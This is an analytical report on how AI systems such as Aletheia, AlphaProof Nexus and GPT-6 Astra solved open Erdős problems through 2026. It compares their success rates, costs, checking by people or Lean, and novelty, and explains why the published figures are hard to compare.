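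An autonomy grade describes who produced the mathematics in one answer. It doesn't reflect the work of finding that answer among 212 candidates, or of correcting a citation and cutting false claims before publication. An agent could get an A for one correct proof even if it also produced a thousand wrong ones.

DeepMind rated the significance of its own results, but a company has little reason to underrate its work, so the zeros are believable. The ratings measure novelty and difficulty more than usefulness. For example, the counterexample for Erdős-1040 is rated 0, but specialists studying small polynomial regions cited it within months.

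Feng and colleagues deliberately left level 2 vague, so that it covers most papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor to extremely influential. They warn readers not to conclude from a C2 or A2 rating that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. The rating was also partly a forecast, since the team had submitted its level 2 papers to journals but didn't report any acceptances.

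### What other mathematicians thought of such results

Bloom's view of AI's early successes was close to DeepMind's. In the paper on FrontierMath Erdős, the test he helped Epoch AI build, he writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. The solutions were often straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He had previously criticized using his list as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and how hard anyone had tried to solve them.

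Liu reports that mathematicians generally regard the solutions of January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. Tao was somewhat more positive about one of them, Erdős-728. He called it a milestone because an AI had solved the problem more or less on its own, in the spirit Erdős probably intended, and nobody had found the same result in the literature. He added that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

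*LeanMarathon* notes that DeepMind's run and OpenAI's work with GPT-5 both drew scrutiny over whether the AI had proved its results or merely retrieved them, and calls this "exactly what a formal proof settles". A formal proof doesn't settle this, because Lean would also accept an argument the model had copied from an old paper.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle in the same winter

In the first version of their Erdős paper, Feng and colleagues listed all the fully autonomous solutions by language models that they knew of, excluding rediscoveries and solutions found in the literature. Aletheia had two complete solutions, Erdős-652 and 1051, and GPT-5.2 Pro had also solved Erdős-652. Six more problems were completely solved only by other efforts: Erdős-205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729.

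Two friends in their early twenties were responsible for several of the six. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and one of DeepMind's co-authors, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, met on a Discord server about AI. According to Quanta Magazine, they began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems in December 2025. The model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word the prompt to make the problem seem easier than it was.

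Price also worked out a routine in which he asked a chatbot for a solution, had a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeated this until he had something that looked sound. Aletheia's loop is much the same, except that DeepMind automated the steps Price did by hand.

Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Erdős-333 on Bloom's site, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved before any human. Within hours he learned that a 1977 paper had already settled it. He wrote that he had now fallen for this twice and found it "quite gut-wrenching". By 4 January the pair had the solution to Erdős-728, which Harmonic's Aristotle then checked in Lean.

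Barreto himself stresses how closely the solutions follow earlier human work. The argument for Erdős-205 resembles a rough one that Wouter van Doorn had posted under the problem. Those for 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who later returned to the subject in response. Erdős-281 already had a solution, although the AI's was different. So most of these results, like Aletheia's, applied known methods to questions that had received little attention.

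GPT-5.2 Pro produced six complete solutions to Aletheia's two, but their success rates can't be compared because nobody recorded how many problems GPT-5.2 Pro's users tried or how often they retried each one. Six successes in 100 attempts would be remarkable, but six in several thousand would be a lower rate than Aletheia's. Tao's estimate of one or two percent is the closest available figure to a success rate for that winter.

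The amount of human help also differed: Aletheia got one prompt per problem, whereas Price kept prompting until a solution looked workable, and the AI solved Erdős-728 only after feedback on a first attempt. Still, Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models were producing most of the new results, ahead of corporate labs with more advanced models.

### AlphaProof Nexus

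In May 2026, a different DeepMind team, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, published *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, which describes AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that writes its proofs in Lean. They ran it on 353 open Erdős statements that volunteers and DeepMind staff had already translated into Lean, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%.

The agent starts from a proof sketch, which is a Lean file with gaps. Several copies of a Gemini model try to fill or rearrange the gaps, and they can pass a small step to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to find Lean proofs. Other models rate the resulting sketches, and the agent builds on the promising ones. Because Lean checked the proofs, people didn't have to read through anything like Aletheia's 137 flawed answers.

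Nine resolved statements are not nine solved problems, because some of the 353 are parts or variants of the same problem. According to Epoch AI, the nine belong to seven problems:

- The agent unambiguously settled Erdős-26, 125, 152 and 846.
- For Erdős-12 it settled two of three parts, and for Erdős-138 only a variant, so both problems remained open.
- Erdős-741 depends on what "density" means. As one counts higher, a set's share of the whole numbers may keep rising and falling instead of settling down. The agent disproved the claim for sets whose share settles at an exact value, and proved it for the highest level to which the share keeps returning. The version that uses the lowest level was still open.

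Lean therefore didn't remove the problem of interpretation that had undone 50 of Aletheia's answers.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. They acknowledge that this leaves out much of the cost of discovery, since they had to run the agent on all 353 statements to learn which ones it could solve. If each statement had cost $300, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, the full run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem.

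They also tested a much simpler agent, in which a language model writes Lean code, reads the error messages and tries again. It reproduced all of the elaborate agent's Erdős successes. The simple agent cost two to five times as much on Erdős-125 and 138, but only about half as much on most of the others. As in the comparison between Aletheia and plain Deep Think, the team used only problems that the elaborate agent had already solved, so the simple agent had no chance to solve any others.

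Success rates like these go out of date quickly. AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 (about 9%) of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Three months later, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported that three general-purpose models had resolved between 22% and 30% of the same conjectures, at a similar cost per solution.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's September 2026 test uses 68 conjectures from 65 problems that Bloom selected as the most difficult and interesting still open. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with at most $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from up to 2022.

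A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. Four other models resolved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The two results were:

- Erdős-74, which Astra disproved for $218 in 15 hours. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though removing a very small number of links makes any finite part of it two-colourable. They expected the answer to be yes, however slowly that number grows with the size of the part. Astra proved that if it grows slowly enough, three colours are always sufficient.
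- Erdős-126, which Astra proved for $247 in 16 hours. It concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. The proof shows that this number eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

A third result, Astra's disproof of Erdős-1, was excluded because it cost $405. The conjecture dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of 2 work, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, but 3, 5, 6, 7 is a better choice for n = 4. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had reached about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

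Astra was able to overspend because OpenAI hadn't announced its prices, so Epoch AI metered the attempts at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and disallowed Erdős-1. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per success, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each. Most of the failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each, so the total was probably nearer $37,000.

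Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, it resolved five of the 68. It succeeded every time on Erdős-74 and 126, twice in four attempts on Erdős-1, and once in three on Erdős-548 and 571. Its cost for Erdős-74 ranged from $47 to $271. Luck therefore strongly affects the results of a test with one attempt per problem, such as the December run.

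### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table sets the four efforts side by side.

| Effort | Problems | Checking | Budget | Successes | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | All 700 marked "open" | People | Unknown | 13 answers to the intended question | 4 apparently new, 2 of them complete |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and others, winter 2025–26 | Users' own choice, total unknown | People, sometimes Lean | Unknown | 6 complete solutions, besides Erdős-652 | Most close to earlier human arguments |
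| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 open statements available in Lean | Lean | A few hundred dollars per solved problem, total unknown | 9 statements from 7 problems | 4 problems clearly settled, but Lean doesn't test novelty |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 conjectures, chosen as hard and interesting | Lean | $300 and 72 hours each | 2 | No earlier proof known, ideas still under study |

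The problems behind the 3% were far harder than those behind the 1.9% and 2.5%, so the three figures don't show that AI made slow, steady progress over nine months. The 3% comes from Bloom's 68 conjectures, which were all still open in August 2026. Most of them were presumably on the list that Aletheia attempted in December, and it solved none of those.

Astra's test left out the easier problems, so its benchmark score is a poor guide to how it would have done on Aletheia's 700. For example, a system that solved 3% of the hardest tenth of the list and 30% of the rest (an invented figure) would solve about 27% overall.

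The successes aren't equivalent either. Aletheia's 13 include five solutions that it looked up, but in a Lean test, finding an old paper doesn't count unless the model can also write the proof in Lean. A model can also fail because it can't translate its own correct proof into Lean, and Epoch AI warns that its scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Human graders would have accepted such a proof from Aletheia.

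The denominators also differ. One problem with three parts counts once in Aletheia's 700 but may count three times among AlphaProof Nexus's 353 statements. Those statements also cover only the problems that people had chosen to formalize in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their successes are concentrated in fields where Lean's library is mature.

A fair ranking would need the same problems, tools, budget and graders for every system. Epoch AI's test meets these conditions for five models, so their results can be meaningfully compared. Astra succeeded on two problems and the others on none, but a difference of two problems is small when results vary so much from one attempt to the next.

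### Tao's four complaints about the evidence

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his International Congress of Mathematicians lecture, Tao (2026) objects that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability doesn't come from controlled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Epoch AI groups these shortcomings into reporting bias, cost, human help and contamination.

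The December run is largely free of reporting bias because DeepMind published its totals for a fixed list of problems. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate, which they cannot do for the GPT-5.2 Pro results from the same winter.

The Aletheia run compares badly on cost reporting, since DeepMind disclosed neither the computing bill nor the hours people spent reading. Reporting for AlphaProof Nexus was slightly better because it included the cost of successes. Only Epoch AI set a budget in advance and included failures in its accounting.

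People gave Aletheia minimal help while it worked on the problems. Each prompt contained the problem, and nobody steered Aletheia towards an argument. People cleaned up the results afterwards, but they described their changes and released the raw outputs.

Contamination affected the run badly, since nine of the 13 good answers were already known. The team deserves credit for reporting this. Using open problems reduces the risk of contamination but does not remove it. Epoch AI says of its own benchmark that a solution to an open problem may still only rearrange old ideas, and that experts can take a long time to tell whether it does.

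Epoch AI also complains that nobody compares different models on the same problems. DeepMind compared Aletheia only with Deep Think, and only on problems that Aletheia had solved.

OpenAI's announcement of 1 August 2026 shows how missing figures can cause confusion. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took this to mean up to $2,000 for each solution, which could make the total ten times as high. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

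Better evidence is possible. Tao points to the second round of FirstProof, in which the organizers ran four AI systems on ten unpublished problems and had experts referee the answers. Seven of the problems got at least one passing grade, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But this took thirty referees, and somebody would have to repeat the work for every new system.

### Do only obscure problems fall to AI?

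DeepMind's team concluded in early 2026 that the problems it answered had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. In March, Feng and colleagues added that they knew of no autonomous result close to the standard of the five leading journals. Both statements were reasonable at the time, but the second was out of date within three months.

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, number 90 in Bloom's database. The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid, with spacing 1/√65, has about 8n pairs. Most of its points have 16 others at distance 1, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions.

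Numbers with more such sums give more pairs, so the count per point grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs per point exceeds a fixed positive power of n for arbitrarily large n.

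According to Liu, the construction uses number fields, which extend ordinary fractions with roots of equations. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied ideas from that branch of mathematics to this problem before. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The *Annals* is one of the five journals that define level 3 on DeepMind's scale, so the result would be an A3 if the model really worked alone.

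People improved on the result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove one version of another old Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

Erdős-90 was still open in December 2025, so it was among the 700 problems that Aletheia attempted, and Aletheia didn't solve it. OpenAI credited the proof only to "OpenAI", and a single announced success doesn't show how often the model fails. Tao's complaints therefore apply when this result is used as evidence of reliability. They matter much less to whether AI can solve a famous problem, because one correct proof is enough to show that it can.

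Bloom changed his assessment accordingly. In the FrontierMath Erdős paper, he calls the solutions to Erdős-90, 146 and 183 a watershed, because all three problems were famous and people had published numerous papers on them. Epoch AI's benchmark page gives his estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre before the benchmark existed. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems were solved. That count includes solutions by humans or AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release that month.

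The release contained 722 manuscripts, which Liu groups into 372 families of results. This time OpenAI disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the results can be compared with the number of attempts. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when they came out. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A checking agent that Liu helped to build found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts that his team examined, though the sample is small and some mistakes in a long proof are easy to repair.

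By then, AI was solving more than Erdős problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. By 20 November these included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude.

The totals in Bloom's database barely reflect this change, and they count a forgotten puzzle the same as the unit distance problem. The database listed 483 problems as solved in January 2026 and 565 in August, a gain of 82. Over roughly the same period, the number of open problems fell only from 700 to 652, because Bloom kept adding more.

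Tao's wiki separates AI's contributions from everyone else's, but it is out of date. When Jiang and colleagues consulted it on 4 September, its latest data were from 30 June, before OpenAI's summer and autumn releases. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on other work, according to Quanta Magazine. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them now that AI can solve them.

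Some correct answers may also be missing from counts of solved problems. Tao wrote in August that the database already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably right, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to check them, and some of the people who posted them said they weren't qualified to check them themselves.
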